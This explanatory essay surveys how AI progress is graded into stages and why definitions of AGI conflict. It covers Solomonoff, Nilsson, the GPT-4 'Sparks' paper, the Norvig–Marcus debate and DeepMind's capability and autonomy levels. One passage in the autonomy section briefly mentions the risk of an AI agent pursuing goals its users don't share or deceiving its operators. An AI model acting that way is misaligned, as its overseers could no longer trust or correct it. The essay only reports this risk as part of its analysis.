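# Stages of AI progress, from cogent to human-level to superhuman, and the dispute over which one is AGI

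## What the stages are and what a definition of each must settle

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that builds machines for work that normally takes human thought. People who track its progress often grade it in stages by comparing what a system can do with what humans can do. The best-known stage is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which several leading AI companies say they are racing towards, but there is no agreed point at which it begins. Fortune (2026) reported that some computer scientists avoid the term because they consider it impossible to measure, while others suspect companies like it for that reason, since a vague milestone makes it easy to claim big strides. The meaning of a statement about AGI therefore depends on whose definition the speaker is using.

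The various schemes share three rough stages. "Cogent" is a working label for the lowest, at which a system reasons coherently across many subjects but remains below human level at most work. For example, a cogent chatbot can explain a clause in a tenancy agreement, help with chemistry homework and draft a complaint to an airline, but a letting agency could not rely on it to manage tenants. A human-level system matches people over a stated range of tasks. A human-level bookkeeping program would close the month's accounts as well as an ordinary bookkeeper does, including writing the emails about missing invoices. A superhuman system is better than every human at the tasks in question. In chess, a mobile phone has been able to beat any human player since about 2009. Being superhuman at one game is far from being superhuman at nearly everything, which is usually called superintelligence.

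Forecasters want stages partly because single finish lines have a poor record. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recalls that Newell and colleagues wrote in 1958 that a successful chess machine would seem to have penetrated "to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They allowed, however, that there might be a trick to chess, something that was to human thought as the wheel is to the leg. As late as 1976, the statistician I. J. Good thought a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine ultra-intelligence very close. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but ultra-intelligence did not follow, so the 1958 caveat proved the better forecast.

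A single threshold for AGI also gives forecasters no feedback until the year they predicted, whereas dating the earlier stages as well can show them sooner that a forecast is off. The essay *agi (disambiguation)* argues that AI's harms and benefits arrive unevenly whether or not anyone has declared AGI, so an all-or-nothing view leads people to wait for a day that may pass unnoticed. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview quoted in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that he no longer thinks of AGI as a moment in time.

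Stages do not remove the problem of drawing lines, however. They multiply it, because each stage needs a boundary of its own.

### The choices behind a definition

The choice of reference group, the humans one compares the machine with, often moves the boundary furthest. "Human" covers unskilled adults, the median skilled adult and the best expert alive, and these people differ enormously. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, wrote that the celebrated systems of their day lacked the common sense of a typical five-year-old, "let alone a fully educated adult professional". Those two reference groups are twenty years of schooling apart. Press definitions such as "AI better than humans at cognitive tasks" usually don't specify the group.

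A definition must also settle which tasks a machine has to do. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. A later proposal, the "coffee test", requires a robot to walk into a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once machines kept struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then of whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection, and each change made the definition easier to meet.

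Once the tasks are chosen, one still has to decide how to test them. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a chapter for the OECD, warns that exams written for people are designed to distinguish between people and can mislead when given to machines. A law exam can leave out many abilities that every human candidate already has, such as noticing that a client has misunderstood the question, but a machine with the same mark may lack them.

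A definition must also settle what share of tasks a system has to do well. If it requires every task, a single task that AI can't do could keep any system from qualifying indefinitely. Using the average instead lets great strength at some tasks hide weakness at others. Many writers require "most" tasks, as OpenAI does in its charter, but that leaves open how to count them.

Reliability, cost and help tend to get less attention than they deserve. Researchers may count a system as able to do a task if it succeeds once in three tries, even though it may be useless in an office at that success rate. Only some definitions include cost. One is the survey term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers machines that do every task better *and more cheaply* than human workers. Help includes corrections from a person partway through a task, as well as the harness, the software that manages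 a model's memory, tools and steps during a test. People use notebooks and calculators too, so there is no obvious rule for how much help is too much, but anyone who reports a result needs to state how much help the system had.

### One system, two verdicts

An example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose a tester sets 100 office tasks, 25 in each of four fields, and records how many in each field a typical adult, a typical professional in that field and an AI system complete.

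| Field (25 tasks each) | Median adult | Median professional in that field | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping | 9 | 21 | 18 |
| Contract review | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| Translation | 2 | 22 | 23 |
| Scheduling | 18 | 23 | 10 |
| Total | 34 | 86 | 66 |

Whether the system counts as human-level depends on which humans it is compared with. It is comfortably human-level against the median adult, with 66 tasks to 34, but below human level against the median professional, with 66 to 86.

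If the standard is to match the median adult in *every* field, the system fails because ordinary people easily beat it at scheduling. Yet it is already slightly better than professionals at translation. Researchers call this pattern, in which the same system is far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, a jagged profile. A total hides these differences between rows. The differences here are mild, and real profiles can range from superhuman to hopeless.

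Suppose the tester counts a task only if the system completes it five times in a row, and the system has a 90% chance of completing each of its 66 successful tasks on any given attempt. The chance of five successes in a row is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%, so the score falls to roughly 39. That is barely above the median adult's score, although a fair test would also require people to complete each task five times. If the system costs $50 per attempt and a professional charges $30, anyone whose definition includes cost will withhold the label whatever the score.

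The "median professional" in the table is four different people. A system that scored 86 would match each specialist at the specialist's own work, but it would far outdo any one of them across all four kinds of work, because few bookkeepers could also review contracts and translate to a professional standard.

### Narrow skill and general ability

The grades for performance on a single task are fairly settled. Performance is *optimal* when no better result is possible, as in noughts and crosses or, since 2007, draughts. It is *super-human* when it beats all humans, *high-human* when it beats most of them, *par-human* when it is similar to most, and *sub-human* when it is worse than most. Chess programs became super-human around 1997 and Go programs around 2017, a year after DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best professionals. Even for single tasks, though, the grade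 depends on which humans are used for comparison. Most people play chess badly or not at all, so a program can be high-human at chess and still lose regularly to club players.

These grades measure depth at one task and leave out generality, the breadth of tasks over which a system reaches a given level. Deep Blue is the standard example. Adams and colleagues wrote that it could not readily apply its skill to any other problem without substantial reprogramming by humans. They made the same criticism of Watson, the IBM system that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Moving its technology to insurance or call-centre work would have taken new programming and human scoring of data, which they compared to performing brain surgery on an employee before each new kind of assignment. One of their requirements for AGI is therefore that new tasks must not require reprogramming the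 agent.

Every computer is already general in one sense. In his lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, Nilsson (2008) quotes Alan Turing's point that a single universal machine can do the work of all the others. But someone has to write a program for each job, and a general intelligence is supposed to manage without that help.

Combining narrow programs might not produce generality. MIRI considers a "Kludge AI" built from the best program for each task, and predicts that it would be terrible at most tasks, mediocre at some and superhuman at a few. People are also uneven, since most are poor or mediocre at most things and good at a handful. According to the essay, the difference is that a person facing an unfamiliar problem can apply what they learned in another domain, while the kludge might not be able to. So "general" can mean either covering many tasks now or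 being able to learn new ones. A tester can count the tasks a system covers, but testing its ability to learn is much harder because the tester must find tasks that are new to the system.

Some researchers doubt that general intelligence exists. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that there is no such thing, artificial or natural, because different problems need different abilities and some of these conflict. Young children, for instance, learn fast but plan badly. This is a reason to doubt any absolute threshold of generality, but a much weaker reason to doubt comparisons between systems, since one may clearly handle a wider range of problems than another.

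*agi (disambiguation)* illustrates jaggedness with the claim that AI discovered new proteins before it could count the letter r in "strawberry". The claim combines specialised scientific software with general-purpose chatbots, so it shows unevenness across the field better than unevenness within any one system.

### Where the vocabulary comes from

Staged forecasts are older than the term AGI. Solomonoff (1985) set out seven milestones in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. Milestone A, already past, was the 1956 Dartmouth summer meeting, where the modern field began. B is a general theory of problem solving, C is a machine that can usefully work on improving itself, and D is a machine that can read almost any English text and use the contents. E is a machine with problem-solving capacity near that of a human in the areas it was designed for. F is a machine with a capacity near that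 of the whole computer science community, and G is a machine with many times that capacity.

He estimated the time between steps. B might take anywhere from 1 to 50 years, more likely 2 to 25. C and D could follow within 5 or 10 years, and E a few years later. He allowed about ten more years for F, long enough to build ten thousand copies of the first human-level machine.

The last step rests on a small model. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, starting at 1. Let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also starting at 1, and *R* the rate of spending on AI computers. Then:

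- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*, so the community grows with spending and with what the money buys.
- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*, so a larger community improves computers faster. Solomonoff set *A* at 0.1733, which doubles computing power per dollar every four years if the community stays at its original size.

Together these give d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*. Because growth depends on the square of *c*, the community reaches infinite size in a finite time for any positive *R*. By Solomonoff's figures, this takes 11.11 years if *R* is 0.1 and 4.62 years if *R* is 1. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down near that point, and claimed only that hundredfold growth in about 11 years seemed very likely. By his figures for hardware costs, the 11 years would begin around 2025.

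The scheme's reference group changes from one human at E to a profession at F, so "superhuman" here means outproducing a community, not just outwitting its best member. The order of the stages was a guess. Solomonoff called B, a general theory of problem solving, the critical bottleneck, but language models now read English and use what they read even though researchers have not agreed on such a theory.

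The term AGI came later, and its earliest known use is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant systems that rival or surpass the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can serve in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. The term did not spread until after 2002, when the researcher Ben Goertzel was co-editing a book with the working title "Real AI" and emailed friends to ask for a less provocative one. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel recalls in MIRI's *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that he thought it lacked pizazz but was the best suggestion he had.

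According to Mitchell, researchers who felt that the field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess used the term AGI to refer back to the original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that divided colleagues into those doing meaningful work and everyone else. Neither purpose required a threshold, and the new term had none. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, concedes that "general" is a problematic word, since every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

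In 2005, Nils Nilsson proposed a measurable standard, the "employment test", using the older term "human-level AI". The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that follows emerging technologies, reproduces the core of his proposal. To pass, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform, and progress is measured by the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably. His sample list includes computer programmer, paralegal, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor, so a machine without a body could not pass. Humans do all these jobs, and Nilsson's reply to colleagues who might call the test far too difficult was "Just what do you think human-level AI means?"

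Nilsson later relaxed his test so that machines need only be able to automate the jobs, whether or not any employer has done so. He left other conditions vague. The fraction of jobs a machine can do depends on how jobs are counted. His list gives geographers and shop assistants one entry each, though far more people work in shops. A system that does nine tenths of every job scores zero if only whole jobs count. MIRI, which leaned towards Nilsson's test as its working definition of AGI, suggested tightening it with an agreed list of occupations and a vocational exam for each, but admitted that this would be a bit unfair, since probably no single human could pass them all.

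## GPT-4 in 2023 and the cogent stage

No AI system of 2023 was anywhere near human level by Nilsson's employment test. Baum and Villasenor (2023), in *How close are we to AI that surpasses human intelligence?*, went through the ten most common jobs in the United States that March, including cashier, janitor and bartender. Most of the ten need far more manual dexterity than the best robots had. In the same month OpenAI announced GPT-4, a large language model, which is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next word. GPT-4 couldn't do most jobs, but it could hold a sensible conversation about almost any subject, and people began to ask whether it was already AGI.

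GPT-4 is a good example of the cogent stage. "Cogent" is not a standard term, and the nearest named equivalent is "Below-human AGI" in *Four Phases of AGI*, an online essay written for policymakers. That name covers systems that are capable across many tasks but tend to be below human level on average. The essay's clearest examples are language models and chatbots such as ChatGPT. A system leaves this phase when it can do a wide range of the valuable things humans normally do. Google DeepMind's scale classifies chatbots of this kind as "emerging" AGI, according to Fortune (2024). Both schemes use "AGI" in the name of their lowest stage, which presupposes an answer to the disputed question of whether such systems are AGI.

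### Microsoft's "Sparks" paper

Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, had access to GPT-4 before the public did. A group of its researchers led by Sébastien Bubeck tested the model for several months and published the 155-page paper "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" in March 2023. As Baum and Villasenor quote it, the paper defines AGI as systems with "broad capabilities of intelligence", including reasoning, planning and the ability to learn from experience, all at or above human level. The definition doesn't specify which humans. The researchers thought GPT-4 could reasonably be regarded as an early version of AGI, "yet still incomplete".

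Bubeck explained the group's methods on Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers* (2023). The researchers were wary of standard benchmarks because they didn't know what text OpenAI had used for training, and it might have included the questions and answers. Google had hidden a code in its BIG-bench test suite so that researchers could detect this kind of leak, and Bubeck said that GPT-4 could reproduce the code. The benchmarks were also too easy for GPT-4.

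As Davis warned, exams written for people don't test abilities that people are assumed to have. GPT-4 passed mock interviews for software jobs at Amazon, Google and Meta, and on the Amazon questions it outscored every human user of the practice website. Bubeck thought it would be misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire GPT-4. An interviewer assumes that a candidate will remember today's work tomorrow, but GPT-4 would not.

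The researchers asked difficult and odd questions whose answers they didn't expect to find online, and discussed the answers with the model. In one test, they asked how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail in a stable pile. GPT-4 suggested arranging the eggs in three rows on the book and resting the laptop on top to make a flat platform for the next layer. In another test, it wrote a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Khaleej Times' *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes both tests.

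A drawing test won Bubeck over. He asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams from code, reasoning that nobody would have posted a TikZ unicorn for it to copy. GPT-4 wrote a program that drew an abstract but recognisable unicorn. The team then deleted the lines that drew the horn and asked GPT-4 to fix the program so it drew a unicorn again, which it did. Bubeck took the drawing as evidence that the model had the concept of a unicorn, with its head, horn and legs.

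Bubeck also acknowledged GPT-4's failures, and planning was a major one. GPT-4 produced its answers one word at a time and didn't try out options before answering. His example starts from a sum, 3 × 7 + 21 × 27, and asks which single digit to change to reach a different total. Suppose the target is 615, which is 27 more than the original total of 588. A person would test the digits in turn. Raising the 3 by one adds 7, raising the first 7 adds 3, and raising the last 7 adds 21, but raising the 1 in 21 adds the 27 needed. GPT-4, Bubeck said, would pick a digit more or less at random. The wrong answer then became part of the text it was continuing, and it would make more mistakes to justify the first.

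GPT-4 also made things up. When the team asked where the McDonald's was at Seattle's airport, it gave gate C2, but the restaurant was at B3. It could solve Olympiad-level mathematics problems but still make a basic mistake adding two numbers. It kept no memory between sessions, and nobody could easily teach it a new concept. Because of these last two limitations, Bubeck accepted his interviewer's phrase "lowercase" AGI for what he had seen.

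These failures matter more given the paper's own definition, which names three abilities. By its lead author's account, GPT-4 could not do one of them, planning, and was very weak at another, learning from experience. The phrase "yet still incomplete" has to account for both weaknesses. All of these findings, good and bad, describe a pre-release model from early 2023, and OpenAI has since released several generations of successors.

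### What outsiders could check

Other researchers could not repeat the tests because Bubeck's group had used an early version of GPT-4, from before OpenAI fine-tuned it to avoid hate speech and misinformation. Microsoft said the public version was less powerful, so a worse unicorn drawing from that version was not evidence about the model in the paper.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised a deeper problem the day after the paper came out. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's architecture or training data, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the model had reasoned its way to an answer or had seen a similar one in training. Davis had also told him that OpenAI was adding users' experiments to its training data. If so, GPT-4 might have been trained on a question after one researcher tried it and before others did.

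The missing horn partly answers this. The team made the damaged program itself, so GPT-4 can't simply have copied the repair from a web page. But it is one success, picked by people who were already impressed. The paper needed to report how often such tests failed, since another Microsoft researcher, Ece Kamar, told the New York Times that the behaviours were "not always consistent". Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University pointed out that the paper calls its own approach subjective and informal, and he saw it as public relations in the format of research. Talia Ringer of the University of Illinois was a little kinder, saying in Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) that the paper had some interesting phenomena and some "really over-the-top claims".

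Marcus also complained that "early yet incomplete" could describe almost anything, and asked whether a calculator might count as well. The comparison is unfair to GPT-4, which could do a far wider range of tasks than a calculator, but the phrase lacks a necessary minimum below which a system would not count as any version of AGI.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Baum and Villasenor quote, thought that people who judge such systems often "mistake performance for competence". In humans, performance usually does indicate competence. Someone who can explain contract law well, for example, can probably also spot a bad contract. People who do well on one mental test also tend to do well on others, and psychologists have long argued about whether a single general factor, known as *g*, explains this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that responses to the "Sparks" claim divided along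 similar lines. GPT-4 could solve Olympiad problems but still botch addition, which is a good reason not to assume without checking that the human pattern holds for machines.

A few people thought instead that the tests were unfair to GPT-4. *Measuring artificial intelligence on human benchmarks is naive*, an online essay, argues that even GPT-2, a much earlier model, was superhuman at predicting the next word, and that people compete with such models only on the small set of predictions they care about. By that measure, GPT-4 was arguably well past human intelligence. But predicting text is a single task, though a very rich one, and the essay acknowledges that it has no principled way to measure generality.

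### The argument that AGI had already arrived

In October 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, and Peter Norvig, a former director of research there who had moved to Stanford, published *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*. They dropped the words "early" and "incomplete", and claimed that the leading language models of the day, including ChatGPT, had already achieved the most important parts of AGI and that people would later recognise them as its first true examples.

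Their case rests on generality. Older systems did one job. MYCIN, a 1970s medical program, only diagnosed bacterial infections and recommended treatment. Even a system that learned several jobs could do only those its engineers had thought of. The new models covered any topic that people had written about online. They could do many kinds of task, from summarising to customer support, in dozens of languages. Some could handle images and sound as well as text.

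The argument depends mostly on "instructability", the last kind of generality on their list. A user can describe a new task in a prompt, or give a few worked examples, and the model will attempt it with no further training. In the essay, they invent the word "equiantonyms" for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, such as "open" and "shut", and ask a model for some, a task no engineer had planned for. In 2012, Adams and colleagues had required that an AGI take on new tasks without reprogramming, and a model that can follow written instructions meets that requirement, at least in form.

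Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledged that the models invented court cases, repeated biases from their training data and got simple arithmetic wrong. The models could also pass law and medical exams without being qualified to practise either profession. But ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer, was also slow, unreliable and hard to use by later standards. It counts as general-purpose because users could program it for any kind of calculation, and later machines improved on everything else. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought that fixing every flaw in a language model, including those that humans share, would amount to building a superintelligence.

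Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought that most commentators resisted this conclusion for four reasons: doubts about the tests, loyalty to rival theories of AI, a belief that humans are special, and worry about the economic effects. The critics' motives don't settle whether they were wrong, and the essay is stronger where it answers an argument. Some critics held that real intelligence has to manipulate symbols by logical rules. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig replied that a definition of AGI should not specify how a system is built, only whether it can pass a good test. If the test is too easy, they argued, someone should write a better one.

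Their own test is less clear. They write that general intelligence calls for a scorecard with many dimensions rather than a single yes or no, but the essay's title amounts to a yes. Instead of a threshold, they propose a difference in kind between systems that can do only foreseen tasks and systems that can attempt any task a user describes. Others have since claimed that newer models have general intelligence, including four academics in a Nature commentary that Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reported.

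### Generality without competence

Marcus (2023), writing with Davis, replied within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, accusing the two of moving the goalposts. After consulting Goertzel and Legg, Marcus had defined AGI as intelligence that is flexible and general, "with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". The 2023 models had some claim to being flexible and general, but very little to being that resourceful and reliable. According to Marcus and Davis, Legg agreed that the essay had lowered the standard for AGI.

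This dispute is partly about the word "AGI" and partly about facts. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig wrote that the models could "perform competently at pretty much any information task" that humans can do in language, so long as someone can measure the results. Marcus and Davis replied with tasks they thought the models could not do competently, such as cross-examining a hostile witness, reading a full-length book and writing a biography without making things up. Marcus's nine-year-old was better than the models at multiplying five-digit numbers. The critics were right about the competence of the models in 2023. Even Bubeck, who was very impressed by GPT-4, advised people to double-check its output and not to use it for anything critical.

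Marcus and Davis's other main argument is weaker. They note that many inventions have uses their makers never planned. Engineers developed graphics chips for video games, and people now use them to train AI, but nobody calls a graphics chip an AGI. That is true, but someone has to write new software before the chip can do a new job. The language models could do a new job given only a description of it, and this is the ability Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had called general.

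The demand for competence is a stronger objection because it undermines the comparison with ENIAC. A slow computer that often breaks down still gets the right answer when it runs, so one can judge how general it is without judging how well it performs. But a model that cites a made-up court case when giving legal advice has failed at the task. To measure a model's generality, one must therefore first decide what level of performance counts. GPT-4 was very general if a relevant and readable attempt is enough, but much less so if a client must be able to use the work unchecked.

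Agüera y Arcas and Norvig gave their critics a fair warning that new models were passing new tests so quickly that it might be wise to wait a few weeks before dismissing them. A list of things AI can't do goes out of date, but the question of how well a system must do them to count as AGI still needs an answer.

### How low the first rung can go

There is still a case for a low bar. A test that demands expert reliability in every field would exclude nearly everyone alive, and it seems odd to deny that people have general intelligence. The essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks* favours early milestones called "baby AGI" and "weak AGI". It argues that when the only milestone is a distant one, people forget how close they are to systems that matter a great deal.

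An informal list of graded definitions sets an even lower bar. Its lowest level, "nano AGI", requires a system to beat random guessing by a statistically significant margin on a multiple-choice test for humans that it did not specifically train on. With four options per question, guessing gets 25% on average. To meet the usual 5% standard of significance, a system would need 33 correct answers on a test of 100 questions, but just under 26% on a test of 10,000. A system barely better than guessing could therefore qualify as a nano AGI if the test were long enough.

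The next level, "micro AGI", requires a system to reach either human-level performance or the best machine score so far on at least two benchmarks that researchers currently use, again without having seen them in training. The second option can be much easier to meet, because if the best earlier program scored 4% on a very hard test, a new program that scores 5% meets the standard for that test. Both benchmarks can be on the same subject, so a system that can only do arithmetic could qualify as a micro AGI.

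GPT-4 would surely have reached the nano level and very probably the micro level, although only OpenAI could have confirmed this because of the condition about training data. *A bad definition of AGI* reports that GPT-4 scores 27% on a 2025 scale where 100% is AGI. The top of the informal list is even further away. It includes a system that can replace humans in every job at a competitive cost and one that can do anything any human can do with a computer. The list counts all of these as kinds of AGI.

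## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Google DeepMind has a scheme that grades generality and performance together. In *Position* (2024), better known as "Levels of AGI", Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, including DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, agreed with Agüera y Arcas and Norvig that generality is crucial. However, like Marcus and Davis, they objected that a model that writes code without being reliably correct is not yet usefully general. They first released the paper in 2023 and last revised it in September 2025.

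### Six principles

The researchers drew six principles from nine existing definitions of AGI. The first is that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it. This rules out Gubrud's comparison with the complexity of the brain. It also rules out the philosopher John Searle's "strong AI", a machine that really has a mind, because scientists have no agreed test for whether a machine has one. They also thought the Turing test inadequate. In that test, a person exchanges text messages with a hidden partner and guesses whether it is human, and in practice the results often show how easy people are to fool.

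The second principle is that a definition has to cover both generality and performance. The third limits the tasks to non-physical ones, including "metacognitive" tasks such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. Physical skill makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI. The researchers allow that a machine might need a body to learn enough about the world.

Fourth, a system qualifies if it could do the tasks, even if the law or public opinion keeps it out of the workplace. Nilsson relaxed his employment test in the same way. Fifth, the test tasks should resemble things that people value, which the researchers call "ecological validity", even if a multiple-choice exam would be easier to mark. Finally, they wanted a series of levels instead of a single endpoint. They based these on the standard levels of driving automation, which gave engineers and policymakers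 common terms for discussing self-driving cars.

### The levels and their thresholds

The scale has six levels of performance. At each level, it separates "narrow" systems, which are built for a clearly defined task or set of tasks, from "general" systems, which can do a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
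| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software, compilers | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa, Watson | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
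| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish | None yet; this would be artificial superintelligence |

Older accounts call level 4 "Virtuoso", the researchers' original name for it.

The levels compare a system with different groups of people. Level 1 uses unskilled humans, level 5 uses everybody, and the levels in between use only adults who have the relevant skill. At levels 2 to 4, a tester would compare a system's English writing with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. The step from Emerging to Competent is therefore small for skills that nearly everyone has and large for rare ones. An ordinary adult can plan a week of appointments almost as well as someone who does it regularly. But most adults can't translate Finnish into Japanese at all,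 so a program that gets a few words right is already Emerging, though it must still acquire almost the whole skill to become Competent.

Morris and colleagues call their ratings of the examples approximate, and one example shows how easy it is to compare a system with the wrong group of people. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures are better than most people can draw. By their own rule, they should have compared it with people who can draw, and it would have to do better than nine in ten of them to count as Expert.

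The DeepMind researchers also suggest that DALL-E 2 may be only Competent in practice, because most users can't write the prompts that get the best results from it. Skilled prompt writers sell their prompts online. The fourth principle, which counts potential, favours the higher grade, but the researchers also want benchmarks to approximate the performance users actually get, which favours the lower one.

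### How many tasks are "most"?

A general system's level is the minimum performance it reaches over most tasks. A Competent AGI must be at or above the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, and may be Expert or even Superhuman at some. "Most" can be read two ways in the paper. In one sentence, a system earns a level by passing "the majority" of a future benchmark. Soon afterwards, the researchers decline to set a figure but expect it to be "a very high percentage", though probably below 100%, since people are inconsistent too and still count as generally intelligent. They give 90% as an example of a possible threshold.

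The two readings can lead to very different grades. Here are the scores of an invented system on ten tasks, as percentiles of the adults who have each skill:

| Task | Percentile |
|---|---|
| Translating a letter | 99 |
| Writing a short program | 97 |
| Answering general-knowledge questions | 96 |
| Summarising a report | 93 |
| Solving algebra problems | 92 |
| Drafting a contract | 91 |
| Planning a week of meetings | 64 |
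| Reading a complicated diagram | 38 |
| Knowing when to ask for help | 22 |
| Learning a new card game over several days | 15 |

If "most" means more than half, the system needs to reach a level's threshold on six of the ten tasks. It is at or above the 90th percentile on exactly six, so it is an Expert AGI, at level 3. If "most" means at least 90%, it needs to reach the threshold on nine tasks. It reaches the 50th percentile on only seven, so it isn't Competent. It is Emerging, at level 1, provided that it at least matches an unskilled person on nine of the tasks.

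The two readings also differ in which changes in skill affect the system's level. Under the first, the system falls from Expert to Competent if its contract drafting drops from the 91st percentile to the 89th. Under the second, its developers can't raise its level by improving its contract drafting or algebra. They must bring two of its three weakest skills up to the 50th percentile for it to become Competent.

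The researchers also leave open whether a system must pass certain tasks whatever its total. The obvious candidates are the metacognitive tasks. They consider the ability to learn new skills essential to generality, because developers can't prepare a system for every use. A system must also be aware of its limits to know when to ask for help. Testers can check this by asking it to predict how well it will do on a task, then to judge how well it did. The researchers add theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want, which a system needs to understand its users. If learning new skills were compulsory, the system in the table couldn't be a Competent AGI under either reading.

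Nobody can list every task that a general intelligence could do, so Morris and colleagues propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding new tasks. To show that a system has not reached a level, a critic only needs to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't do adequately. Showing that it has reached one takes much longer, but the researchers think any undiscovered failures will eventually be too specialised or unusual to matter in practice.

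### Why autonomy has its own scale

OpenAI's charter makes autonomy part of AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems" that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues keep the two apart because the amount a system does on its own is partly up to the people who build and use it. They give autonomy six levels:

- **0, no AI:** a person does everything.
- **1, tool:** a person controls the task and uses AI for routine parts of it, such as checking grammar.
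- **2, consultant:** the AI does substantial work, such as summarising documents, but only when a person asks.
- **3, collaborator:** the person and the AI work as equals and agree on goals together.
- **4, expert:** the AI leads, and a person gives guidance or does some of the subtasks.
- **5, agent:** the AI is fully autonomous.

Greater capability makes a higher level of autonomy possible, but people may still choose a lower one. Even when cars can drive themselves everywhere, a driving instructor will want one that the student has to drive. A company could likewise build an AGI and use it only as a consultant.

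The risks depend on both a system's capability and its autonomy. People may trust an AI consultant too much, while an AI agent may pursue goals its users don't share. The researchers expect mass job losses to become a concern at the Expert level of capability, although Expert systems would also make fewer mistakes. They associate extreme risks, such as an AI deceiving its operators, mainly with the two highest capability levels. Autonomy also depends on metacognition, since a level 5 agent must act as people would want without constant supervision and know when to consult them.

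Some of the predictions about autonomy in *Levels of AGI* now look too cautious. The paper described full autonomy as likely only with Exceptional AGI or superintelligence, and gave autonomous personal assistants as an example of something not yet possible. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a more recent DeepMind paper, lists feats by AI systems that it describes as not general enough to be AGI. In one case, AI translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. In another, it autonomously found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them.

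"Levels of AGI" partly allows for this by saying that a general system may be given more autonomy at the tasks it does best. A system's overall level is therefore a poor guide to how much it can do alone, which is another reason to keep the scales separate.

### Which level counts as AGI

"AGI" appears in the names of levels 1 to 4 of the general column, but Morris and colleagues write that "Competent AGI" best matches many earlier definitions, including Legg's. They place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at Emerging, and think OpenAI's fits Exceptional better. The scheme is useful partly because two people who disagree about whether GPT-4 was AGI might still agree that it was at level 1.

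The paper's assessment of current models is out of date, despite the 2025 revision. It still rates the leading language models "as of this writing in September 2023", as Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy.

In a newer assessment, Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" to mean Competent AGI and call current models "already superhuman in many respects (but not yet general enough)". This is background to their discussion of superintelligence, which they define as outperforming large groups of experts. They don't support the assessment with scores on a benchmark of the levels.

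DeepMind's researchers have settled on a level to call AGI, but they don't describe it consistently. They also describe AGI as roughly as intelligent as a single human, and as reaching the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Read strictly, the levels paper sets a harder standard for Competent AGI, because it compares a system with the median adult who has the relevant skill, such as someone who can translate or someone who knows contract law. A system could match the median member of the public at both translation and contract law and still be useless to a client.

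### Legg's minimal and full AGI

Legg used different terms in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast interview with Hannah Fry. He defined "minimal AGI" as an AI agent that can do at least the mental tasks that a typical person can. He argued that a system below this bar would fail at things we expect of people, and that many people would fail to meet a much higher one. "Full AGI" covers everything that human minds can achieve, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. Superintelligence goes beyond that, but he said he had tried several times to define it and had found serious problems with every definition.

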